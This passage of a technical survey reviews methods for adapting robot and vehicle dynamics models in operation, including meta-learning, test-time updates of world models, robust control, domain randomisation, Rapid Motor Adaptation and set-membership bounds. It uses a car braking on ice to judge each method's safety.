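During operation, the controller repeats the gradient step before every action. It adjusts $\theta$ to $\theta'$ using the last $M$ observations, plans with $\theta'$ by MPC, carries out the first action and goes back to $\theta$. As with a sliding window, observations older than $M$ steps have no influence. In the tests with simulated runners, $M$ was 16 or 32. The method assumes that the dynamics stay constant over each stretch, which is false just after an abrupt change, when the window still holds data from before the change.

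Such training makes the braking car's estimate more accurate. Suppose half of the training roads allow 6 m/s² at full braking and the other half allow 3 m/s². The car taps its brakes lightly and takes four measurements, each of which gives the full-braking value with a standard error of 3 m/s². Their average has a standard error of 1.5 m/s². A gradient step moves the estimate some fraction of the way from its starting value to that average, and training sets both the starting value and the fraction. The best starting value is the mean of the training roads, 4.5 m/s². Each road differs from this mean by 1.5 m/s², so the best fraction is 1.5² / (1.5² + 1.5²) = 0.5. The typical error is then 1.06 m/s², compared with 1.5 m/s² for the four measurements alone. With a single measurement, the typical error would be 1.34 m/s² with training and 3 m/s² without it, so training in advance helps most when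 data are scarcest.

But this training minimises the average error over all the roads, which does not necessarily make the car safe. On ice, the estimate after four measurements averages 3.75 m/s², and a car that plans with this value will brake too late.

### Tests on simulated and real robots

Nagabandi and colleagues first simulated a two-legged runner and a four-legged walker. They disabled joints or legs, sometimes in the middle of a run, and had the runner cross hills and a pier of floating blocks. Every learning method received data equivalent to 1.5 to 3 hours of real operation. They compared the meta-trained model with an ordinarily trained network, which they tested both with fixed weights and with a gradient step on recent data at every time step. The updated network did better than the fixed one in unfamiliar conditions, but it adapted slowly and did worse when the dynamics changed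 fast. The meta-trained model beat both in every test, so the gain came from preparing the weights for the gradient step, not from the step alone.

On the pier and when the walker lost a leg mid-run, the adapting model did better than a model trained on unlimited data from the test environment. The pier's blocks differ in damping and friction, so a single set of weights probably has to compromise between them and can be wrong about the current dynamics even after training on the pier. The adapting model can adjust to the current block.

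The real robot was a small, fast machine with six legs and one motor on each side. Nagabandi and colleagues recorded about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces (carpet, styrofoam and turf). On these surfaces, the robot followed set paths about as well with the meta-trained model as with a fixed model. For a figure of eight on carpet, the tracking scores were 5.28 and 5.21 respectively (lower is better). They then removed a leg, tilted the ground, attached a load for the robot to pull and miscalibrated its position estimate, none of which had occurred in training. In these tests, the robot followed its paths much more closely with the meta-trained model than with either the fixed model or the ordinarily trained model updated with gradient steps.

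### Updating a world model while it plans

Current work applies the same idea to world models that take camera images as input. Many of these have a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each image $o_t$ into a list of numbers $z_t$, called a latent state, and a predictor $f$ estimates the next latent state from the current one and the action. The planner searches for actions whose predicted latent states are close to the latent state of a goal image.

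*AdaJEPA* adds an update to the MPC loop. The controller plans, carries out the first block of actions, observes the result, adjusts the model and plans again. The adjustment is one gradient step on the prediction error over the five most recent transitions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i}\lVert f(z_i, a_i) - z_{i+1}\rVert^2$$

The next image provides the training target, so the data needs no labels. The step changes only the final layers of the encoder and the predictor. It treats $z_{i+1}$ as fixed because otherwise the encoder could reduce the error to zero by giving every image the same latent state. The model returns to its original weights at the start of each episode.

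The update takes 0.01 to 0.03 seconds on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor. Planning takes 0.24 to 9.5 seconds, depending on the model and the search method. A car at 12 m/s would travel less than 0.4 m during the update and between 3 m and 114 m during planning. For these models, computing the update does not limit how quickly the controller responds.

*AdaJEPA* tests two changes in dynamics, both in a maze that a simulated ball-like agent must cross. When the agent's mass fell to a fifth of its original value, a sampling planner reached the goal in 82.0% of episodes with the frozen model and 86.7% with the adapting one. When damping rose twentyfold, the figures were 76.0% and 78.7%. Those gains are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. With no change in dynamics, the frozen model's success rate was 84.0%, so there was little loss to recover.

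In JEPA-TTT, Zhang and colleagues tested eight harsher changes, including one that rotated every command by 90 degrees and another that delayed each command by a step and sent it to the wrong axis. The procedure from *AdaJEPA*, modified to work without a goal image, raised the average task score only from 0.267 to 0.297. It discards its updates after each episode. In three of the four tasks, an episode lasts 50 steps and the controller replans every five, so there is time for only about ten gradient steps. JEPA-TTT instead keeps the updated weights and all the new data from one episode to the next. It updates only the predictor, at most once per replan, and reached a score of 0.678. In a comparison with equal numbers of updates, the score was 0.729 when the weights were carried over and 0.289 when they were reset.

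The score also depended on how the method used its data. Averaged over the whole test period, it was 0.368 when each training sample began at a replanning point and was used once. It rose to 0.495 with more updates on the same samples, to 0.548 with samples that began at every time step, and to 0.571 with repeated random draws from all the data stored so far.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a new model for each changed environment, on 3,000 episodes recorded there. These new models averaged 0.761, so adaptation closed about five sixths of the gap between the frozen model and models trained on the true dynamics. Adaptation did much worse than the new models on two changes to a robot arm, scoring 0.758 and 0.688 against their 0.999. The comparison slightly overstates how well adaptation did, because its score of 0.678 uses the best of ten evaluations for each change.

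The amount of experience behind these scores is a bigger concern for safety. The model trained for 500 episodes of 50 steps each, or 25,000 steps, under a single change that stayed fixed. Such training can help a robot with a permanently damaged arm, but a car cannot practise braking on the same ice hundreds of times. Constant updating can also make a good model worse. When nothing had changed, 500 episodes of further training lowered the arm's average score from 0.9995 to 0.944.

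### Small corrections around a fixed model

Changing millions of weights on a handful of observations is risky, and it may be unnecessary. Soni, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Sandwich-Residuals*, leave the encoder and predictor untouched and learn small corrections to what goes into the predictor and what comes out. Writing $u_t$ for the encoded action and $p_t$ for the encoded readings of the robot's own position and motion, the main corrections are

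$$\tilde u_t = u_t + r_{\text{in}}(u_t, p_t), \qquad \tilde z_{t+1} = \hat z_{t+1} + r_{\text{out}}(\hat z_{t+1})$$

where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the output of the frozen predictor. A further correction adjusts the encoded image. All of them start at or near zero, so an episode begins with essentially the original model. After each block of actions, one gradient step updates the corrections on the last five transitions.

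The corrections have 99,520 parameters, between 1% and 3% of the number that *AdaJEPA* changes in the same models. Over 21 test conditions, they raised the success rate from 49.2% to 65.0%, while two versions of the larger update reached 63.4% and 68.2%. Only four of these conditions changed the physics. Seven changed the appearance of the scene, three used objects of a new shape, one used new maze layouts, and six matched the training conditions. Updating fewer parameters does not reduce computation time by the same proportion, because the gradient still has to pass back through the whole predictor.

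Where a correction is applied can matter more than its size. In one test, Soni and colleagues blurred the images and doubled the gain of the controller that moves a pushing tool, so the same command had a different effect. Removing the 210 parameters that correct the action lowered success from 87.6% to 77.6%. In a maze with blurred images and strong damping, removing the action correction lowered success by only 2 points, and most of the improvement came from the output correction.

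*T2-z* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the adjustable part to 32 numbers. It builds on a video model with about five billion parameters, which predicts camera images from a starting image, a sequence of robot actions and a vector $z$ that describes the environment. No one specifies in advance what $z$ should represent. Training alternates between updating the network on all environments together, with the vectors fixed, and updating each environment's vector to reduce the prediction error there, with the network fixed. Since all environments share the network, $z$ is useful only for encoding how they differ. When only friction varied, the learned vectors lined up in order of friction, and when mass and friction both varied, they spread out along two directions that matched the two properties.

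In a new environment, the robot performs one or two sequences of random actions. The method then fits $z$ to the results in 40 gradient updates, without changing the network. To choose an action, it predicts a video for each candidate and picks the candidate whose video comes closest to the goal.

Zhou and colleagues varied friction, gravity, mass and the wiring of a light switch in simulation. On a real robot they varied the spring in a door latch, the weight of a ball, the balance of a stick and the stiffness of soft tubes. Compared with a frozen baseline trained on the same variants without a vector $z$, their method raised the rate of successful actions from 37.9% to 74.2% over seven simulated tasks and from 26.5% to 70.8% over the four real tasks. The real tests were small. The door task's rates of 22.22% and 55.56% are multiples of one ninth, which suggests nine trials or a small multiple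 of nine.

An alternative method that used the same trial data to update small added modules throughout the network reached only 44.8% in simulation. The low dimension of $z$ seems essential. When Zhou and colleagues instead fitted a vector of 3,072 numbers in the friction task, success dropped from 72% to 24%. One or two trials can determine a few unknowns if earlier training has established which unknowns matter.

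### Learning from failed actions

Robots often fail in changed conditions, and their failures are poor examples to imitate. But Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Juno* that a failed action is still a good observation of the dynamics. For example, a robot that misses a cup still records correctly where its hand went. Their system has a policy that turns images and written instructions directly into movements, and a world model that helps train the policy. After collecting attempts in the new conditions, they update the world model on all of them. They then freeze the world model and retrain the policy on only the successful attempts.

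With noise added to a real arm's camera images, success rose from 8 to 13 out of 20 trials, and under flickering coloured light it rose from 11 to 14 out of 20. These gains are about 1.6 and 1.0 standard errors, so chance could account for them. The noise and the light changed what the robot saw but not its dynamics, and since the policy changed along with the model, the results do not show how much the model contributed. The procedure is also slow. In each condition the robot makes 40 attempts, and then ten passes over the data and 400 further training steps follow before it acts again.

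The principle still matters for safety because failed attempts supply some of the data on emergencies that a controller rarely collects while it works well. But the robot has to fail first, which is acceptable when the failure is a dropped cube but not when it is a car crash.

### Inferring the dynamics from recent history

In-context adaptation leaves every weight fixed during use. The network receives a record $h_t$ of recent states and actions as an extra input, and predicts

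$$\hat s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, h_t)$$

If the training data come from many variants, the network can lower its error by learning to recognise from $h_t$ which variant produced each sample. A car model of this kind would use the last second of brake settings and decelerations to predict a shorter or longer stopping distance. The model adapts as it computes a prediction, without gradient steps, so no update can damage its weights. Old dynamics stop affecting the prediction once the data they produced have left $h_t$.

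Nagabandi and colleagues tested an early version that replaced the gradient step with a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past inputs from step to step. The recurrent version did well where a longer history helped to identify the situation, but the gradient version was better overall, so they used that one on the real robot.

Zhou and colleagues more recently found a similar result when they compared their method, which fits 32 numbers by gradient steps, with an encoder that computes the numbers from the trial recordings in a single pass. In simulation, the encoder's success rate was 51.8%, compared with 74.2% for gradient fitting and 37.9% for the model with no adaptation. On the real robot, the encoder succeeded 31.9% of the time and gradient fitting 70.8%. The gap was small for changes in gravity, where the encoder predicted positions more accurately, with an average error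 of 5.9 pixels against 7.3, but chose successful actions slightly less often. Zhou and colleagues designed both methods, so a specialist in history encoders might have built an encoder that performed better.

One reason for the difference is that an encoder has to learn a general rule for reading histories, and that rule may fail on a history unlike those in training. Fitting runs a new search for whatever explains the current data, and it can use any number of trials. However, it takes 40 forward-and-backward passes through a very large network, while the encoder needs one forward pass.

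Giving a model a history does not by itself make it adapt. The frozen models of Zhang and colleagues also received the last three camera frames, yet their average score fell from 0.679 under the original dynamics to 0.267 after the changes. Each model had trained under one set of dynamics, so its training never required it to use the history to distinguish between different dynamics.

### Changes outside the training variants

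Training in advance helps only if the new situation resembles the old ones. In the braking example, the training roads allowed 6 or 3 m/s². Suppose the car now meets wet ice that allows only 1 m/s². After four light-brake measurements, the estimate averages 4.5 − 0.5 × 3.5 = 2.75 m/s². At 12 m/s, the planner would allow 26 m for stopping, but the car would need 72 m. With 36 measurements, the best fraction is 0.9 and the estimate averages 1.35 m/s², but the planned distance is still only 53 m. An estimate from the new data alone would be noisier, but it would not be biased towards the training roads.

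Neural networks can do better or worse than this simple rule. The robot with the missing leg shows that a model can cope with a fault that was absent from its training. Nagabandi and colleagues tested this directly with a simulated arm subject to outside forces, training several models on equal amounts of data but different ranges of force. The model trained on the widest range did best in testing, and the one trained with no forces did worst. Three models trained on intermediate ranges performed about equally under a constant force outside all three ranges. Varied training therefore helped even when it did not include the exact test condition.

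*AdaJEPA* contains similar evidence on objects of different shapes. The adapting model succeeded in 45.8% of tasks with new shapes when it was trained on 16,000 trajectories of a single shape, and in 51.9% when the same number of trajectories covered four shapes. Adaptation during use also requires the encoder to capture what has changed. If two surfaces look the same and the encoder discards the slight difference in motion between them, adjusting the predictor cannot restore it.

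In other cases, the model may not be what limits performance. Soni and colleagues raised the density of the agent in the maze tenfold. The agent reached the goal in 38.0% of episodes with the frozen model, and in 39.6% to 42.8% with the three ways of adapting it. Either a few gradient steps could not correct the model, or the heavy agent accelerated too slowly to arrive within the time limit even with an accurate model. The study does not include a run with the true dynamics, which would have shown which explanation is right.

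### Whether the benchmarks require inferring the dynamics

A model's success rate may rise after adaptation even if it hasn't learned the new dynamics, because a mediocre model might improve with any extra training on the task. Soni and colleagues adapted the models both with and without a change in the physics, so their results can be used to check for this. Each figure is the percentage of 250 episodes that ended in success.

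| Task and change | Frozen model | Update to last predictor block | Update to first predictor block | Small corrections only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, no change | 80.8 | 86.0 | 84.0 | 81.2 |
| Maze, density × 0.2 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Maze, density × 10 | 38.0 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 40.4 |
| Maze, damping × 50 | 46.4 | 52.0 | 59.2 | 66.0 |
| Pushing, no change | 62.0 | 75.6 | 82.4 | 77.6 |
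| Pushing, controller gain × 2 | 53.2 | 80.8 | 91.2 | 88.4 |

In the pushing task, the frozen model did 8.8 points worse at double gain than at normal gain. The small corrections added 35.2 points at double gain, four times that loss. They also added 15.6 points at normal gain, so a large part of the improvement must come from repairing ordinary errors in the model. With adaptation, the robot did better at double gain than at normal gain, which suggests that doubling the gain made the task easier for a controller with a decent model.

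The maze with strong damping is a clearer case, because the adaptation does seem to respond to the new dynamics. The frozen model lost 34.4 points, and the corrections recovered 19.6 of them, although they had barely helped in the unchanged maze. But with lower density, the frozen model did better than before the change, and all three kinds of update made it slightly worse.

*AdaJEPA* uses the same maze, and its frozen model had performed well despite a twentyfold rise in damping. The paper suggests that the model may already adapt in context from its three frames of history. A simpler possible explanation is that three frames show the agent's speed, and frequent replanning from the observed position can correct moderate errors without any knowledge of the damping. The drop to 46.4% at fiftyfold damping, with the same type of model and the same history, fits this explanation better.

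A benchmark requires inference only if the right prediction depends on something that the current observation does not show. The tasks of Zhou and colleagues meet this condition because their video model is given one starting image, and the same push on the same block has different results under different friction. In the light-switch task, a hidden rule determines which of two buttons works. The frozen model and all three rival methods chose correctly in 50% of cases, the rate expected by chance, compared with 87.5% with the fitted vector. A stricter check would be to give a model the vector or history from a different environment. If its success rate stayed the same, it could not have been using that information.

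### Task success and safety

None of these six studies counted collisions or constraint violations. Nagabandi and colleagues measured reward and distance from a path, Zhang and colleagues measured a task score, and the other four studies measured the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that bumps into a maze wall loses some time, but if it still reaches its goal, the attempt counts as a full success. These experiments therefore cannot show whether a higher success rate goes together with fewer accidents, though it may well.

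The papers also offer little evidence of how the robots behave between the change and the recovery. Zhang and colleagues plot task scores from the 500 episodes of adaptation, but each point averages 50 episodes, which could hide a run of failures just after the change. Zhou and colleagues' method fits its 32 numbers only after the robot has tried random actions in the new environment. One clip from the friction task lasts about two seconds (41 frames at 20 frames per second), and in that time a car at 12 m/s travels 24 m, the entire distance it needs to stop on ice. The oldest method here, from 2018, is still the closest to the time scale of the braking example, adapting in less than a second. Even that method gives no guaranteed bound on the updated model's prediction error, and a safety filter needs such a bound to set its margin.

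## Fixed robust controllers and policies that adapt without a model

Two groups of researchers doubt that updating the model faster is the best way to keep a system safe. The first group designs a single controller for all the conditions the system might meet, so the controller doesn't have to change when, for example, a road freezes. The second group adapts the system's behaviour directly, because they think a robot can learn how to respond to ice without predicting how far it will slide.

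### Designing for the worst case

In robust control, the designer lists the possible systems in a set $G$, where each member $\theta$ is one combination of parameters. If $C(K,\theta)$ is the cost of running controller $K$ on system $\theta$, the worst-case design is

$$K_{\text{robust}} = \arg\min_K \max_{\theta \in G} C(K,\theta)$$

As long as the true system belongs to $G$, its cost cannot exceed this maximum. The controller needs no new data and does not have to detect the change. Suppose full braking slows the car from the earlier example at between 3 and 6 m/s². At 12 m/s, the worst-case design assumes 3 m/s² and starts braking at least 24 m from the wall. It stops in time even if the ice begins only 20 m from the wall, where perfect knowledge of the surface under the wheels came too late to stop the car before the wall.

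A fixed robust controller has to be cautious even in good conditions. If the driver can see 24 m ahead, a dry road allows a speed of √(2 × 6 × 24) ≈ 17 m/s, but a car controlled for the worst case has to stay at 12 m/s on every road. The guarantee also holds only within the range of conditions the controller was designed for. On wet ice that allows a deceleration of only 1 m/s², a car braking from 12 m/s would still be moving at 9.8 m/s after 24 m.

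The cost $C(K,\theta)$ is usually defined for a constant $\theta$, but the environment may keep changing, and a system that switches between two stable linear systems can be unstable. To cover such changes, the designer can look for a single Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that never rises under any $\theta$ in $G$. Meeting this stricter requirement can take a smaller range or a more cautious controller.

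Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compared methods for controlling an unknown linear system with a quadratic cost, using parameters estimated from $N$ experiments. One method, certainty equivalence, treats the estimate as exact. Their robust method instead minimises the largest gap between its cost and the best possible cost over a confidence set around the estimate. For both, the bound on the excess cost shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The robust bound has a larger constant, but it can hold after fewer experiments, because a robust controller can stabilise the system with only a coarse estimate. This suggests using a robust controller just after a change and the estimated model once there are enough data. However, the analysis assumes a fixed system, and it compares upper bounds, which may not always rank the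 methods correctly.

### Training on random variations

Worst-case designs are hard to compute for complicated robots. Domain randomisation replaces the worst case with an average over simulations. As *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes it, the training program draws new physical parameters at the start of each episode, runs ordinary reinforcement learning under them, and repeats this until the policy stops improving. For a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of parameters, the objective is

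$$K_{\text{DR}} = \arg\min_K \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[C(K,\theta)\right]$$

The usual condition for success, that the training range covers the true dynamics, is not enough for safety. Suppose that braking early carries a penalty of 1 point, a crash carries a penalty of 50, and the policy cannot tell an icy road from a dry one. If 1% of the simulated roads are icy, braking late has an average penalty of only 0.5 points, so training favours a policy that crashes on every icy road. If 3% are icy, the average rises to 1.5 points and training favours braking early. In the linear problem of Fujinami and colleagues, a policy that fails on rare cases cannot have a low average penalty, because the penalty for an unstable system is infinite. The penalty for a crash in a simulator is normally finite.

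Several experiments show how the width of the training range affects performance. *GzDRL* (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor to balance a pendulum, either with fixed parameters or with mass, inertia and motor response varying by up to 10%. Over 1,000 test episodes with random parameters, the average reward was 440 after fixed training and 643 after varied training. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid robot followed its commanded forward speed with a typical error of 0.35 m/s after training on a narrow range, 0.20 m/s on a medium range and 0.27 m/s on a wide one. The paper attributes the larger error on the wide range to conservative behaviour. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), the best width depended on both the task and the learning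 algorithm, so designers cannot assume that a width that worked for another robot will suit theirs.

For tasks that need precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomising only what remains uncertain. This is good advice, but it weakens the claim that a robust policy can do without an accurate model. Domain randomisation also needs a simulator, which is a dynamics model, although the robot doesn't use it in operation.

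### Rapid Motor Adaptation

A policy that receives information about the current conditions can adjust to them instead of using one compromise for all conditions. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) showed in *RMA* how a walking robot could infer this information in a fraction of a second. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, trains two networks in simulation and then runs them on a four-legged robot without further training.

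In the first stage, the simulator supplies 17 numbers $e_t$ that the real robot cannot measure directly, including the load, the strength of each motor and the friction. An encoder $\mu$ compresses them into a summary $z_t$ of eight numbers, and the policy $\pi$ uses this summary together with the robot's state $x_t$ and previous action:

$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the encoder's summary only has to capture what matters for choosing an action. If a heavy load and weak motors call for the same action, they can share a summary.

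In the second stage, another network $\phi$ learns to estimate the summary from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. Training minimises $\lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert^2$, which is possible because the simulator supplies the true $z_t$. The simulated robot acts on the estimate during this stage, so the training data include the stumbles that bad estimates cause. On the real robot, $\phi$ runs ten times a second and the policy a hundred times. Neither network predicts the next state, so the robot works without a dynamics model.

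Kumar and colleagues tested the method in simulation under conditions that changed once every 100 steps on average and varied over slightly wider ranges than in training.

| Policy | Information about hidden conditions | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | None | 62.4% |
| Explicit system identification | Estimated physical parameters | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | Estimated summary | 73.5% |
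| Same policy with the simulator's values | True summary | 76.2% |

Estimating the physical parameters gave worse results than ignoring them, which supports the view that a robot can respond well without an accurate description of its environment. In the last row, perfect estimates would have prevented failures in only 2.7% of runs, while 23.8% of runs failed even with the true summary. Most of the remaining failures must therefore come from the policy, the information missing from the summary or the limits of the robot, rather than from estimation errors.

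With the second network switched off, the real robot rarely fell under loads above 8 kg, but it was so cautious that it did not move forward. With the network on, it carried up to 12 kg, its own weight, with a high success rate, and it crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. The network's estimate changed only after the feet had begun to slip. A walking robot can often recover from a slip, but a car at 12 m/s travels 6 m in the half second of motion that the network uses as input.

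### Correcting the commands of a frozen policy

Rapid Motor Adaptation requires training the policy with the summary as an input. Many current policies that work from images and written instructions are large networks that are expensive to retrain for every hidden change. In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave such a policy frozen and correct the commands that carry out its plan. They argue that the plan is usually still right after a physical change. For example, an arm whose motors have weakened should follow the same path to a cup, but it needs stronger commands.

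The policy plans a short block of commands at a time. After each block, RoboAda computes which commands the original robot would have needed to produce the motion that actually occurred. If the arm moved half as far as expected, the answer is half the command sent. The method then compares three hypotheses for each direction of movement: the robot is unchanged; it scales and shifts every command; or its response depends on its state, as when it picks up a heavy object. Each hypothesis $m$ gains weight $w_m$ when it predicts new motion well. If it predicts that a command $x$ has the effect $a_m x + b_m$, and its gain $a_m$ has variance $v_m$, the corrected command for a planned movement $p$ is

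$$x^\star = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, a_m (p - b_m)}{\sum_m w_m\,(a_m^2 + v_m)}$$

apart from a term for correlated errors in $a_m$ and $b_m$. Take a planned movement of 0.20 and equal weights on "unchanged" ($a=1$) and "half strength" ($a=0.5$), with no offset or uncertainty. The command is 0.15 / 0.625 = 0.24. Once all the weight is on half strength, it rises to 0.40. The correction thus grows with the evidence.

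Across five policies and eleven physical changes in simulation, RoboAda raised average success from 27.8% to 62.9%. In a comparison on one of the policies, it reached 69.6%, against 33.0% for the frozen policy, 44.8% for a version of Rapid Motor Adaptation and 52.3% for the meta-learning method of Nagabandi and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the last two methods for their own set-up, which may have put them at a disadvantage. When nothing had changed, RoboAda matched the frozen policy's 95.0%, while the meta-learning method fell to 81.3%. Keeping "unchanged" among the hypotheses seems to matter most when commands are merely noisy. In that case, the frozen policy succeeded in 58.9% of episodes and RoboAda in 62.8%, but fitting only the scale-and-shift hypothesis lowered the rate to 50.9% because the controller reacted to the noise.

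RoboAda is nevertheless a model-based method. It uses an inverse-dynamics model, which takes a motion and returns the command that produces it, and each hypothesis predicts the effect of a command. It avoids a large model of the whole scene. A test with the true scale, offset and delay again separates estimation errors from other limits. On the changes that these values describe, success was 29.2% with the frozen policy, 77.9% with RoboAda and 82.9% with the true values. Estimation errors therefore accounted for few of the remaining failures. Another likely cause is that a weak arm sometimes needs commands beyond the permitted maximum, which better estimates cannot fix.

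The fitted scale took four to six blocks of commands to reach its true value, and the first block always runs uncorrected. The experiments counted completed tasks but not collisions, and the method does not guarantee that the corrected system stays stable.

### Learning from the outcome of an attempt

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, also keep all network weights fixed during use, but their method changes what the policy does as well as how strongly it acts. The policy takes a list of numbers $q$, called a belief, as an extra input. A forward dynamics model uses the same $q$ to predict the outcome of each action. After an attempt, a few gradient steps adjust $q$ to reduce the prediction error, and the policy acts on the new value. Training rewards adjustments that lead to good next actions, so that an error such as a bar tilting to the left moves the robot's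 next grip in the correct direction.

The method includes a dynamics model, but the robot uses it only to turn prediction errors into corrections, not to plan. On doors that look alike but open in different ways, the robot succeeded in 97% of cases with five gradient steps per attempt, compared with 61% without adaptation and 68% when a network processed the history in a single pass. A real robot pushing an unevenly weighted bar needed an average of 2.9 attempts with adaptation and 5.6 without it, over ten trials at each of three positions of the centre of mass.

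The robot usually needed more attempts when the dynamics were unfamiliar. Li and colleagues divided the range of each hidden parameter into five bands, trained on the first, third and fifth, and tested on the other two. Picking up the bar then took 4.56 attempts instead of 2.25, and pushing it took 6.34 instead of 4.48, although sliding a brick took only slightly more. These test values still lay between values seen in training. As in *Juno*, the robot can adapt only after a failed attempt.

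### Action Flow Matching

In *Action Flow Matching for Continual Robot Learning*, Murillo-González and Liu (2025) also correct actions, but they keep a planner and continue to update its dynamics model. When the prediction error exceeds a threshold, a second network changes the planned action $a^0$ into an action $a^1$ that should bring the robot closer to the state the planner expected. They train this network without any data from changed environments. For each training example, they choose a state and two actions at random, use the original model to predict the result of the second action, and record that result as if the first action had caused it. The network learns to turn the first action into the second, given this mismatch.

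The test used a simulated ground vehicle that had to follow waypoints while its speed and steering responses changed, sometimes so much that commands worked in reverse. Over 22 combinations of track and change, the method scored 81.4%, compared with 47.2% for the best rival in the main comparison. The score appears to be the share of waypoints reached, because values such as 0.18 with no variation over five runs cannot be a share of successful runs.

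The paper's separate tests without the action correction, however, show that updating the model produced almost all of the improvement in this experiment, which supports the bottleneck claim. Averaged over the same 22 cases, the results are 43% for the original model with no updates, 83% with an update at every step, and 81% with both updates and corrected actions. The average number of steps was also nearly the same, about 3,240 without the correction and 3,250 with it. The correction helped in some cases, and on a simulated quadrotor with a changing mass it reduced the tracking error by an average of 6.6%.

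### A fixed policy with an adaptive controller underneath

In the August 2026 tutorial by Vernade and colleagues, a fixed policy decides how a robot should move, and a simple adaptive controller makes the joints follow. The robot is Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner with six powered joints. Reinforcement learning trains the policy for a million steps in an unchanging environment. The policy then runs for another million steps, and the damping in every joint halves after the first 200,000, as it might after lubrication.

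When the policy sets the joint torques itself, its performance falls sharply. In the hybrid version, it outputs a desired angle $r$ for each joint, and a low-level controller computes the action from $r$, the measured angle $\vartheta$ and its rate of change $\dot\vartheta$:

$$a = k_r r + k_\vartheta \vartheta + k_{\dot\vartheta}\dot\vartheta$$

For a joint with damping ratio $\zeta$ and natural frequency $\omega$, the effective damping is approximately $2\zeta\omega - k_{\dot\vartheta}$. If the damping ratio falls to half its original value $\zeta$, setting $k_{\dot\vartheta}$ to $-\zeta\omega$ restores the original damping. The joints then behave nearly as they did in training, so the policy needs no update.

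The controller finds this setting by model-reference adaptive control. It compares the joint's motion with a reference model of how the joint should respond, and adjusts $k_{\dot\vartheta}$ to reduce the difference. The reference model is a fixed linear dynamics model that Vernade and colleagues fitted to 200,000 steps of normal running. It describes the desired joint behaviour, so the controller never has to model the changed joints. This is an advantage for the direct view, because many adaptive controllers can track a target without persistent excitation when they do not have to identify every parameter.

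In the tutorial's plots, the adaptive version recovers effectively after the change, while fixed low-level gains help only slightly, but the tutorial gives no numerical scores. The test also favoured the adaptive version, since the designers knew that only the damping would change and adapted only the matching gain. The runner's contacts with the ground do not fit a linear model, so the designers replaced the usual tracking error with a one-step prediction error, which removes the original method's theoretical guarantees. They also had to use a very small step size to keep the robot stable.

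### Checking an action against a constraint

Supporters of dynamics models can answer the direct view without relying on task scores. A constraint such as "do not reach the wall" concerns the future, so a controller can check an action against it only by predicting where the action leads. A walking policy outputs joint positions, which cannot be compared with a distance to an obstacle, so a collision may be the first sign that the policy is wrong. Vernade and colleagues note that the standard reinforcement learning objective does not include constraints, so designers have to express them as costs, and the policy may still violate them while it learns. A model makes it easier to build constraints into the choice of action, as a safety filter does.

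This reply is weaker against worst-case design, where the engineer can check the constraint in advance for every system in the range. A network can also learn to estimate how likely an action is to end in a collision without predicting the next state. But if it learned on dry roads, it will rate braking 13 m from the wall as safe, and on ice this rating is wrong for the same reason as the old dynamics model's stopping distance. The rating is also harder to correct in time. A controller can compare a predicted speed with the measured speed a fraction of a second later, but it can check a collision forecast only after the car has stopped or hit the wall.

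## Bounding the model's error and restricting action

A safety filter can tolerate a large error in its dynamics model if its bound on that error is correct. Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 12 m/s on ice that limits its braking to 3 m/s². Its controller estimates 4.5 m/s², with an error bound of 1.5 m/s². It plans for the worst case, 3 m/s², so it starts to brake 24 m from the wall and stops in time. Another controller has a better estimate, 3.3 m/s², but its error bound of 0.1 m/s² is too small. It plans for 3.2 m/s², starts to brake 22.5 m from the wall and hits it at 3 m/s.

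Some researchers conclude that safety depends more on a trustworthy bound than on an accurate model. In their view, accuracy matters mainly because it allows a smaller bound, which lets the car drive faster or pass closer to an obstacle. But the bound also comes from past data or assumptions, and a change in the environment can make either wrong.

### Discarding the values that the data contradict

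Least squares picks the parameter value that fits the data best. Set-membership estimation keeps every value that could explain them. The designer supplies a starting range $\Theta_0$ that contains the true value, and a limit $\bar v$ on the measurement error. In the braking model $y_t = \varphi_t\theta + v_t$, each new measurement removes the values that would require an error larger than $\bar v$:

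$$\Theta_t = \Theta_{t-1} \cap \{\theta : |y_t - \varphi_t\theta| \le \bar v\}$$

Suppose the car's deceleration under full braking is initially known to be between 1 and 8 m/s², and the sensor is never off by more than 0.3 m/s². The car brakes at half pressure on ice and measures 1.6 m/s², which is possible only if full braking gives between 2.6 and 3.8 m/s². A second measurement of 1.4 m/s² allows 2.2 to 3.4 m/s², so the two together leave 2.6 to 3.4 m/s². The controller plans for the lowest value, at which the car needs 27.7 m to stop from 12 m/s. As long as the parameter is constant and the assumptions hold, the true value always stays within the range. The range remains valid while the car coasts, although coasting doesn't narrow it.

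If the parameter can change by up to $\delta$ per step, the estimator has to widen the old range by $\delta$ on both sides before it applies each new measurement:

$$\Theta_t = \left(\Theta_{t-1} \oplus [-\delta, \delta]\right) \cap \{\theta : |y_t - \varphi_t\theta| \le \bar v\}$$

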